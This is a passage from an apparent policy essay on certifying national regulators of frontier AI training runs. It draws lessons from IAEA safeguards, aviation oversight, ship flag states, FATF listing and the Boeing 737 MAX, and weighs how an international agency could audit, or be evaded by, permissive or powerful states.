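The original 1974 text suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's inspections. As Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) point out in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, the IAEA therefore couldn't check that a state qualified. It granted the exemption because it had no information to the contrary. A state could also build a reactor and remain exempt until it put nuclear material inside. Saudi Arabia was building a research reactor while it held one of these protocols, which it gave up in the year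 to June 2025.

The IAEA's board tightened the terms in 2005. A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility can no longer get a protocol. A state that gets one must file an initial report, accept inspections to verify it, and tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a facility.

Every state with an old protocol had to agree to the new terms. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 86 states with the revised text and 13 with the original in June 2025, twenty years after the decision. The IAEA now refuses to draw any conclusion about whether states with the original text are keeping to their safeguards agreements. Its summary for 2024 puts 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in this group. This hasn't persuaded every state to update its protocol, and the European Union was still urging the remaining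 states to do so in June 2026, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The revised protocol is a good model for AI because it avoids the original's mistakes. Selmark could have a light set of duties as long as it declared its chips, let inspectors check the declaration and told the agency when it decided to allow a large data centre. Its exemption would end with that decision, before construction began. The agency should also be able to change the terms for every state at once, because asking each one to agree could take twenty years.

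### Borrowing somebody else's inspectors

Selmark needs real supervision once it hosts a large data centre. Trager and colleagues think a highly capable national regulator would be infeasible for smaller or less developed states, so they want the agency to offer monitoring as a service. Selmark would still impose any penalties.

This would spare Selmark the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date as standards change, and protecting its computers from thieves. One team of inspectors serving many countries should also cost less than a team in each. Trager and colleagues add that the international agency might spend less on certifying a state that uses the agency's monitoring.

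The arrangement works only if Selmark acts on what the inspectors find. If they discover that Kestrin is training an undeclared model, someone in Selmark has to order the data centre to stop that day, and the operator has to obey. Trager and colleagues say the monitoring must be "credibly connected" to the state's enforcement, but don't explain how to achieve this. Selmark's law could impose a temporary stop automatically when the agency reports a serious violation, and a court could review the stop afterwards.

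Selmark would also have no firewall to protect company secrets from the international inspectors in the building, and Lorvania might object to their examining its leading company's model. The inspectors could examine only the chips, electricity use and customer records, which cover most of what a host state needs to know.

In assessing Selmark, the agency would also be judging partly its own work. If its inspectors missed a hidden training run, its auditors would have to report that failure. Trager and colleagues separate the organisation's certification and monitoring arms, which helps, but both would answer to the same governing body. It would be better for auditors from other states to review the countries that use the service.

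### Sharing or delegating an authority

Small states could also pool their money to set up a joint authority. Regional aviation safety bodies range from those that only advise national regulators to those that do the regulators' work for them. An ICAO manual favours bodies based on a formal legal agreement, because such an agreement commits the members more firmly and makes it easier for them to delegate tasks.

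Members of the Eastern Caribbean authority have delegated the most. They have handed over almost all their safety functions, and the authority legally acts as a single regulator for all of them. Ratajczyk, in a Leiden University study of regional bodies, notes that delegation on this scale remains exceptional. It has not guaranteed good results either. The FAA had this joint authority in Category 2 in April 2025, and when a shared regulator falls short, all its members lose their good standing.

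A regional body can take a long time to build. Eight West African states, including Senegal, Mali and Côte d'Ivoire, began a cooperative aviation project in 2004 and turned it into a regional body, URSAC, in 2019. An ICAO directory still puts URSAC at Level 1, the lowest of three, which covers advice and coordination. According to the directory, URSAC intends to raise money partly through charges on passengers and airports, but these are not yet operational. The commission of the states' economic union has been contributing since 2012.

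Seven of their neighbours, including Nigeria and Ghana, set up a regional organisation more quickly. According to another ICAO list, they began the project in 2005 and the organisation was operating by 2010. Five years would still be a very long time to leave a frontier data centre unsupervised.

Euratom, the European nuclear community, has much stronger powers. European Commission inspectors check nuclear material in plants across the EU. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or, with the member state's agreement, put the company under outside management for up to four months. Member states still have to enforce the penalties. Euratom's members already had a common court and a habit of obeying joint institutions, so five poor states that agreed to share an AI authority shouldn't expect to match it quickly.

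Selmark might find it easier to delegate supervision to a single state. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention allows something similar for aircraft. If an airline leases an aircraft registered in another country, the two governments can agree to transfer some or all of the registering country's safety duties to the airline's home country. The registering country is then no longer responsible for those duties, and other states that have accepted the article must respect the arrangement once officially notified.

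For AI, Selmark would be like the country where an aircraft is registered, and Lorvania like the airline's home country. The two could agree that Lorvania's authority will license and monitor Kestrin's training runs in Selmark. That authority already has Kestrin's safety case, knows its engineers and can see the company's secrets without creating another way for them to leak. This is probably the fastest way for a host state to get competent supervision.

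But Lorvania, as supervisor, would also be the state with the most to gain from Kestrin's success. A lessor can inspect its aircraft when the lease ends, whereas Selmark may never learn what Kestrin trained on its territory. Selmark should therefore keep the right to stop the data centre on its own authority, and the agency should receive the same monitoring reports as Lorvania. If Lorvania loses its certificate, the agreement should transfer supervision to the agency that day, because Selmark wouldn't be ready to take it back.

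### Can outside help build a regulator?

Kyrgyzstan is an encouraging case. In 2016, ICAO's auditors found two significant safety concerns there, one in personnel licensing and one in aircraft operations. Kyrgyzstan resolved both through a project that ran from February 2017 to May 2019, according to ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success*.

ICAO organised 11 missions to Kyrgyzstan. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training schools in France, Britain and Singapore gave free places. Fifteen Kyrgyz inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. The government changed its aviation laws and gave more money to the regulator, which hired new inspectors. The country's effective implementation score rose from 65.28% to 72.41%.

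ICAO's regional office spent only 71 working days on the missions, about a third of one employee's year, not counting the time of the donated experts and the Kyrgyz staff. An AI agency that ran 20 projects of this size would need between six and seven years of staff time, plus any experts it could borrow.

Kyrgyzstan took much longer to regain access to the EU market. The EU banned its airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). By then the country had scored about 86% in the preliminary results of another ICAO audit in 2024, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. Its regulator had also suspended the certificates of five airlines and left only seven active, as ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports.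 Foreign experts can write a handbook for inspectors, but a state's own regulator has to ground unsafe airlines.

Even with the EU ban lifted, each Kyrgyz airline needs suitable aircraft and its own EU approval before it can fly to Europe, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026).

This is one success, and ICAO had good reason to publicise it. Worldwide, states' scores for resolving safety issues rose by only two points in a decade, so Kyrgyzstan probably isn't typical. The project also took 27 months, which is a problem for AI because Kestrin could have completed 11 training runs of 72 days each in that time. Selmark would need the agency or Lorvania to do the monitoring while its own inspectors were learning.

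### What would be left for the state to do?

Suppose the agency monitors the data centre, Lorvania judges the safety case and donors train the staff. Selmark would still have to pass a law against unlicensed training runs, let the agency's inspectors in, report plans for new data centres and stop a run when necessary. No outsider can do these things without taking over part of Selmark's government.

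One could question whether this still counts as a licensing authority, since Selmark would formally issue the licence but nearly always follow somebody else's advice. Its signature would still matter, because a court in Selmark could enforce a stop order from its own government much more easily than one from a foreign official. The audit would also be simpler, since the agency could skip the exercise with planted faults and time an unannounced shutdown of the data centre instead. Selmark would pass if the chips were idle within a few hours, and fail if a minister first had to ask Kestrin's permission.

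A more serious objection is that this creates two classes of member. International inspectors would work inside data centres in small countries, while the United States and China would have their own regulators and an occasional audit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar arrangement, which many small states resent. They might accept it more readily for AI if the service were voluntary and they could replace it with their own authority whenever they were ready. Trager and colleagues mention that chip exporters could make international monitoring a condition of trade, but expect this to be controversial.

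The cost looks manageable. A state with no large data centre could probably do its part with one official, who might also have other duties. If that official cost $100,000 a year, 180 states would spend $18 million in total. A host state might need about ten people, including lawyers, engineers and someone on call at weekends. Ten is a guess, but it's in a similar range to the 15 inspectors Kyrgyzstan trained in three areas of aviation. At $150,000 per person, including overheads, Selmark's ten-person office would cost $1.5 million a year.

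A data centre with 20,000 chips, rented at $2 per chip-hour, would take in about $350 million a year if it were always busy. A fee of less than half a per cent of that income would pay for the whole office. But Selmark needs its ten people before the first chip is switched on, when the data centre has no income. The simplest solution is to make the operator pay the first two years' fees when it applies to build.

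## Could a permissive state qualify on paper?

A permissive state, one that could supervise developers closely but chooses not to, could qualify quite easily if the agency looked only at its laws and institutions. In shipping, finance and aviation, governments have met the formal requirements and still supervised badly. The most effective pressure on them has come from countries whose ports, banks or customers they needed. That pressure would be hardest to apply to the states with the leading AI developers.

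### Five ways to pass without supervising anyone

Suppose Pelmora, another invented state, is rich, has plenty of engineers and wants Kestrin to move there from Lorvania. Kestrin will come only if it can keep buying foreign chips and selling abroad, so Pelmora needs the agency's certificate. Pelmora starts by copying Lorvania's licensing statute, so an auditor who compares the two texts will find nothing missing.

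Next, Pelmora sets up an authority with a director, a website and a budget for 40 technical posts, but offers salaries so low that it fills only five of them. The government can blame a shortage of specialists, which is a real problem in many countries. To recognise this as an excuse, auditors would have to consider what Pelmora can afford. A poor state might also have only five inspectors, but it wouldn't be giving data centres large tax breaks.

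Pelmora's version of the law also treats an application as approved after 30 days unless the authority objects. The authority has a staff of five, so most applications are approved without anyone reading them, and no official has to sign a bad decision.

When the authority does read an application, it lets Kestrin choose the tests, run them and report the results. Regulators of any advanced technology rely on companies to some extent, because a company knows its own product best, but Pelmora's authority relies on Kestrin completely and never repeats a test.

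Finally, Pelmora can exempt a project from the system by calling it military. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their plan, so Pelmora's defence ministry could sign a contract with Kestrin, declare the training run military, and let Kestrin sell the finished model to the public a year later. The boundary between military and civilian AI is hard to police because the same companies do both kinds of work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

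The Chicago Convention also exempts military aircraft, but a military AI model is much easier to move into civilian use than a fighter jet, because it only has to be copied. The agency could close part of the gap by requiring a licence for any model that enters civilian use, whatever its origin, and asking for its training records. The training run would still be unsupervised, and the ministry could use the model in secret for as long as it liked.

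### Ships that choose their regulator

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it, and that state is responsible for its safety. Some states register only ships linked to their own citizens or companies. An open registry also accepts foreign-owned ships, for a fee. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia, pay less tax and hire a crew from almost anywhere. If Liberia became too strict, the owner could register the ship in another state. States with open registries therefore compete for customers, and can do so by being lenient.

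The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, writes most of the safety rules but doesn't enforce them on ships. In 2016 it made audits of its member states compulsory. The auditors examine how a government carries out its duties, including how it oversees the private bodies that survey many ships on its behalf. An audit may reveal that a country has hardly any inspectors, but the IMO can't close that country's ship registry or stop its ships from sailing.

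Under port state control, countries can inspect foreign ships in their harbours and detain those too dangerous to sail. In Europe and the North Atlantic, 27 active members coordinate this work through an agreement called the Paris MoU. The table uses inspection figures for 2023 to 2025 from the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), and the detention rates are calculated from those figures.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate (%) | List |
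|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2 | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9 | Black |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the world's largest open registries, and together they account for about a third of these inspections. All three are on the white list of better-performing flags, so selling registration to foreigners doesn't have to produce dangerous ships. A large registry has a commercial reason to keep its record clean, because a detention costs the shipowner money and the owner can move to another registry. Comoros and Tanzania also register foreign-owned ships, but their inspection results are much worse.

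The comparison is imperfect because inspectors pick ships partly by risk and some flags attract older vessels. But these differences are unlikely to explain why inspectors detained Cameroon's ships 24 times as often as Norway's.

Panama's place on the white list may seem odd, since the average detention rate over the three years was about 4%. The reason is that the list compares each flag with a fixed yardstick of 7%. The published limits fit this formula, where N is the number of inspections:

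limit = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the white list if its ships are detained fewer times than a lower limit, and on the black list if they are detained more times than an upper limit. For Panama's 5,731 inspections, the limits are 369 and 433. Its ships were detained 338 times, which puts it on the white list. The overall detention rate rose to 4.18% in 2025, well above its level before the pandemic, yet 40 flags are on the white list and only ten are on the black list. Because the pass mark is fixed, standards can decline for years before any flag changes category.

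The formula also shows why AI regulators would be harder to rank. Suppose inspectors examined eight models that Pelmora's authority had approved. The same rule would put Pelmora on the black list only if at least three of them failed. If the authority wrongly approved one model in four, Pelmora would still have about a 68% chance of staying off the list. Port inspectors can identify bad flags because they carry out more than 16,000 inspections a year.

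Ships can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if their flag is on the white list of flags with good records and the flag state has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. However, the state only has to show that it underwent the audit, not that it did well. An AI agency should take the audit's results into account, because otherwise Pelmora could meet the requirement by hosting auditors, whatever they found.

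The Paris MoU also warns about substandard ships that escape port inspection by passing along its members' coasts without entering their ports. Some ships fly the flag of a state that never registered them, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. Similarly, Kestrin could sell its model only in countries that don't check licences, or a fraudster could show customers a forged licence.

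*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* credits the Asia-Pacific inspection scheme with helping to reduce dangerous shipping, citing a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate. The inspectors' main claim to success is only moderately convincing, because better ships would lower both rates even if inspections did nothing. However, the inspectors found faults in about 65% of their 35,546 inspections in 2025, so flag states were clearly missing many faults.

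### What grey-listing changes

FATF, the anti-money-laundering body that rates laws and results separately, publishes two lists of countries three times a year. The grey list contains countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them. The black list contains those that have made too little progress and aren't cooperating. Grey-listing puts pressure on a government because foreign banks may demand more paperwork from customers in that country, charge them more or drop them, though it doesn't prohibit any transaction.

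Blacklisting can change laws fast. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, describes FATF's first blacklist, which named 15 jurisdictions in June 2000. The four largest offshore financial centres, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, quickly met all of FATF's demands. Seven others made significant concessions, and three did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru moved too slowly to satisfy FATF. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that later listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

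The evidence on behaviour is much less encouraging. Nershi reports that 96% of states are at least largely compliant with the requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet field experiments on customer screening found compliance rates of 30% in the United States and 52% in Britain. These figures cover different requirements, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that a country can have the expected laws while its companies ignore an important part of the system. Nershi also found large differences in how well countries enforced a new rule for cryptocurrency exchanges, and the official evaluations didn't adequately measure those differences.

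Researchers disagree about how much money a country loses when it is put on the grey list. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimate that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, based on data from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from other influences such as interest rates and growth, they used lasso, a statistical method that picks the most useful control variables from a large set.

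Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller drop in inflows, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and combined a method similar to lasso with a comparison of financial flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, inflows would fall by roughly $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion under their estimate and by $3.8 billion under Kida and Paetzold's. When a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss.

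Others doubt that this market mechanism has a general effect. Morse estimated that listing cut bank inflows by around 15%, but the sample included only ten listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) included all 47 listed countries in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, the estimated fall was about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Listing probably reduces inflows, at least for some countries. The newest study better separates the effect of listing from the effect of earlier bad news, so its smaller estimates are more credible. Even if the harm is small, governments may pass laws because they expect it to be large.

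The harm also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and capital. For the 2000 blacklist, Nershi compared each listed country with a weighted blend of similar unlisted countries. Over the following decade, a third of the countries in the sample had lower GDP per person than expected from the blend. Poor countries were almost unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors suffered more. Pelmora would be quite vulnerable because it wants to sell AI services abroad.

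None of this shows that listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured money flows, not laundering, and they cite work arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years later. This doesn't prove that listing failed, because FATF lists countries that already have serious problems. But a new statute and removal from the list are not enough to show that much has changed.

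### The 737 MAX and a regulator everyone trusted

A regulator can fail even in a state that isn't permissive. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, assesses other countries' authorities, and the United States scored far above the world average in ICAO's audits. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

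Boeing had fitted the plane with software called MCAS that could push its nose down without the pilots doing anything. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control.

American law allows the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. Late in development, Boeing made the MCAS software much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know this and let Boeing leave the software out of the manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Congressional investigators blamed both the company's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

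The FAA had good reason to delegate, since it could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and flying became very safe under this system. But the people doing the checks depended on Boeing for pay and promotion, and an international review found signs that some had faced undue pressure. An ordinary audit in 2016 would have found a strong law, experienced inspectors and excellent manuals. An auditor would have had to pick one important design change and follow it from Boeing's engineers to the officials who needed to know about it to find the fault.

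Auditors could do the same at an AI authority. They might choose a change that Kestrin made to a model after its halfway tests, such as letting it run for a week without supervision, and check when the authority learned of the change and whether anyone repeated the tests. The authority should also repeat some of Kestrin's tests itself, without telling Kestrin in advance which ones.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials may rely on a company for information, hope to work there later, or see its success as the country's, so capture rarely requires bribery. Until 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Several governments now have one ministry both promote and regulate AI.

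The agency would find capture difficult to measure, because an authority that agrees with a developer may be right. Auditors could ask for every case in the past three years in which the two disagreed, and check which side gave way. If the authority can't name any, its officials are probably not asking difficult questions, though it is possible that developers gave them no reason to object.

### Does enforcement make treaties work?

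Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties covering trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five fields mostly had no measurable effect, and a few seemed to make matters worse.

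For those five fields, the reviewers compared treaties with and without four features: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement showed promise for making treaties more effective. In a Nautilus interview, Hoffman defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. This finding weakens the case for an AI agency that would only audit states and publish reports, because those are forms of oversight and transparency.

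The review has important limits. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* reports that only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers don't choose which ones to study at random. The team also converted different outcomes to a common statistical scale, which allows comparisons between child labour and pollution but gives little indication of an effect's practical size.

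The link between enforcement and success may not be causal either. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. If so, adding a penalty clause to an AI treaty that states didn't want to follow would achieve little, or would keep reluctant states from signing. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence on when each feature helps.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also seemed to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators at big conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group partly because, if it can go ahead alone, governments holding out for weaker rules have less power to stall the wider talks.

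### Remedies, and who could block them

If the agency suspects that Pelmora is supervising Kestrin in name only, it could start by testing results. The dates on the authority's files would be a clue that is easy to check. If 18 of 20 approvals took effect on the thirtieth day and the authority hadn't sent the applicants any questions, that would suggest nobody had read the applications. The auditors would need Pelmora's permission to open the files and Kestrin's cooperation to trace a design change. Either could refuse on grounds of secrecy, unless missing evidence counted against the state.

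Unannounced audits would make it harder for Pelmora to borrow staff for the week of the visit. Pelmora would have to agree to them in advance and give inspectors long-term visas, since a visa application before each audit would warn it that they were coming. Governments might also be reluctant to request an audit. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 28 years. Accusing a government is a serious diplomatic step, and the accuser may be wrong or may fear an inspection in return.

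The agency could avoid this by choosing which states to visit by lottery, so that nobody would have to accuse anyone. If each state had a 10% chance of a visit every month, its chance of at least one visit in a year would be 72% (1 − 0.9^12). The visits would be expensive, though, and the council could quietly stop them by cutting the travel budget.

Publishing findings requires less cooperation, since the agency's secretariat can release them itself. The danger is the delay before publication. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that under FATF's procedure, at least 27 weeks pass between the assessors' visit and the meeting that discusses their report. The country comments on drafts in the meantime, and the member governments have the final say over the wording. Kestrin could finish two 72-day training runs in those 27 weeks and be well into a third. An AI agency should publish urgent failures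 within about two weeks and the full report later.

Governments may also fight over which states appear on a list. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* warns that member states are politicising FATF's lists. A council that can't edit the auditors' findings would have less opportunity to do this, but it could still pressure the auditors.

Importing states could copy the port inspectors. Before Kestrin sold a new model in Marovia, Marovia's authority could ask for the licence, repeat a few tests and share the results with other buyers. This is probably the best check on Pelmora because it doesn't depend on Pelmora's goodwill. But Marovia would need skilled testers and a government willing to annoy companies that want the model. Kestrin might also refuse to give the testers deep access and offer only the version that customers will use.

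Even a thorough test at the border comes too late to reveal what happened during training. Trager and colleagues' proposal goes further and would keep out goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. That would hurt Pelmora much more, but a customs officer would struggle to find out which model had helped to design a washing machine. The rule seems workable for models and online services, where the supplier can name the model, but very difficult to apply to ordinary goods.

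The last remedy is to suspend or withdraw Pelmora's certificate. The council would have to vote for this, and then other states would have to stop selling chips to Pelmora or buying its AI services. Pelmora's allies could block the vote, and its customers could ignore the result.

Trager and colleagues' proposal to make trade restrictions against offenders a condition of certification would help with the second problem. Governments normally have to organise themselves to punish an offender, and each hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this rule, the punishment would be automatic unless governments organised themselves to stop it.

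The agency could handle the vote similarly by letting each certificate expire after, say, three years unless auditors recommend renewal. Pelmora's friends would then need to win a vote to keep it certified, whereas under the usual rule they only need to stop its critics from winning a vote to revoke its certificate.

An organisation can change its members' behaviour by threatening to expel or suspend them. Austria changed its bank secrecy laws after FATF threatened to remove it, according to Nershi. In early 2013, FATF also warned Turkey that it would suspend the country's membership unless Turkey did more to criminalise money laundering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force*. Neither Austria nor Turkey could easily have managed without access to banks in other member countries.

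### The states the agency can't afford to refuse

The agency's hardest decision would be whether to withdraw a certificate from the United States or China. Suppose the American licensing authority fails its audit because it approves every application from the largest developers. If the agency withdraws the certificate, members are supposed to restrict trade with the country that makes many of the best models and designs most of the best chips. The members' own companies, hospitals and armies may depend on those models and chips. The United States could also stop paying its share of the agency's budget, expel the auditors and persuade its allies to leave the agency.

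If members don't apply the restrictions, Pelmora will ask why it should face them. If the agency grants the certificate anyway, the auditors will have vouched for a regulator they don't trust, and other states will cite the decision to defend themselves. Either way, the agency would have much less authority over the states it can discipline, and it would have failed in the country where a mistake might do the most damage.

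The most tempting compromise is a provisional certificate with a list of faults to fix. It keeps the auditors in the country and avoids a crisis, but a powerful state might get it renewed indefinitely. FATF's dealings with the United States are a mild example. In 2016 FATF gave the country the lowest possible marks for transparency about who owns companies. The United States stayed off the grey list because its other marks were good, so this wasn't necessarily favouritism. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

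FATF has put members such as Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list, but no G7 country. In 2025, only three of the jurisdictions on its lists were in the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence. Richer countries may have better controls on average, but the field experiments in the United States and Britain make it hard to believe the difference is as large as the lists suggest.

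International bodies have occasionally suspended a major power, as the Paris MoU did with Russia in May 2022 and FATF did in February 2023. But both acted after Russia had invaded Ukraine and its relations with most of their other members had collapsed, so neither case shows that such a body would suspend a powerful state for failing an audit.

The best reply to this pessimism is that importers can act without the agency. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, the FAA still considered the plane safe. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU's regulator on the 12th and the United States on the 13th, all without a ruling from ICAO. The EU's regulator had previously relied heavily on the FAA's work, but it carried out its own review before the plane flew again in Europe in 2021. The affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

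So foreign regulators can discipline even the most respected authority in the most powerful country. But they acted only after two crashes, and airlines could fly other planes in the meantime. Countries that import AI might get no such warning and have no substitute. Their position would be stronger if they restricted only new models and let customers keep the ones they already used. That would disrupt buyers less, while an American developer would still lose the foreign income it was counting on to pay for its next model.

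Mutual suspicion could also keep audits strict. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's certificate on trust, so each would want strict audits of the other and would find it awkward to demand weaker ones for itself. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a precedent. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah.

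Those inspectors mainly had to check what came out of the gate, which is closer to counting chips than to reading a rival's safety cases. Governments that distrust each other therefore have reason both to demand inspections and to refuse them. The two governments might even find it easier to approve each other's regulators while smaller states face the strict audits.

Other countries could make such a bargain harder by publishing their own tests of American and Chinese models, and by refusing new models from a state whose licensing authority had failed. If the EU, Japan and India were among them, neither American nor Chinese companies would want to leave that market to the other side. The group could probably insist on visible measures, such as prompt incident reports and a proven power to stop a training run, but it would have much more trouble forcing either government to refuse a run that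 its military wanted.

If the agency finds that a leading state falls short, it should withhold the certificate but keep the state as a member. The agency's auditors could then keep visiting, and importers would know what to check for themselves. A strict entry condition would prevent a state that had never qualified from being a member without a certificate.
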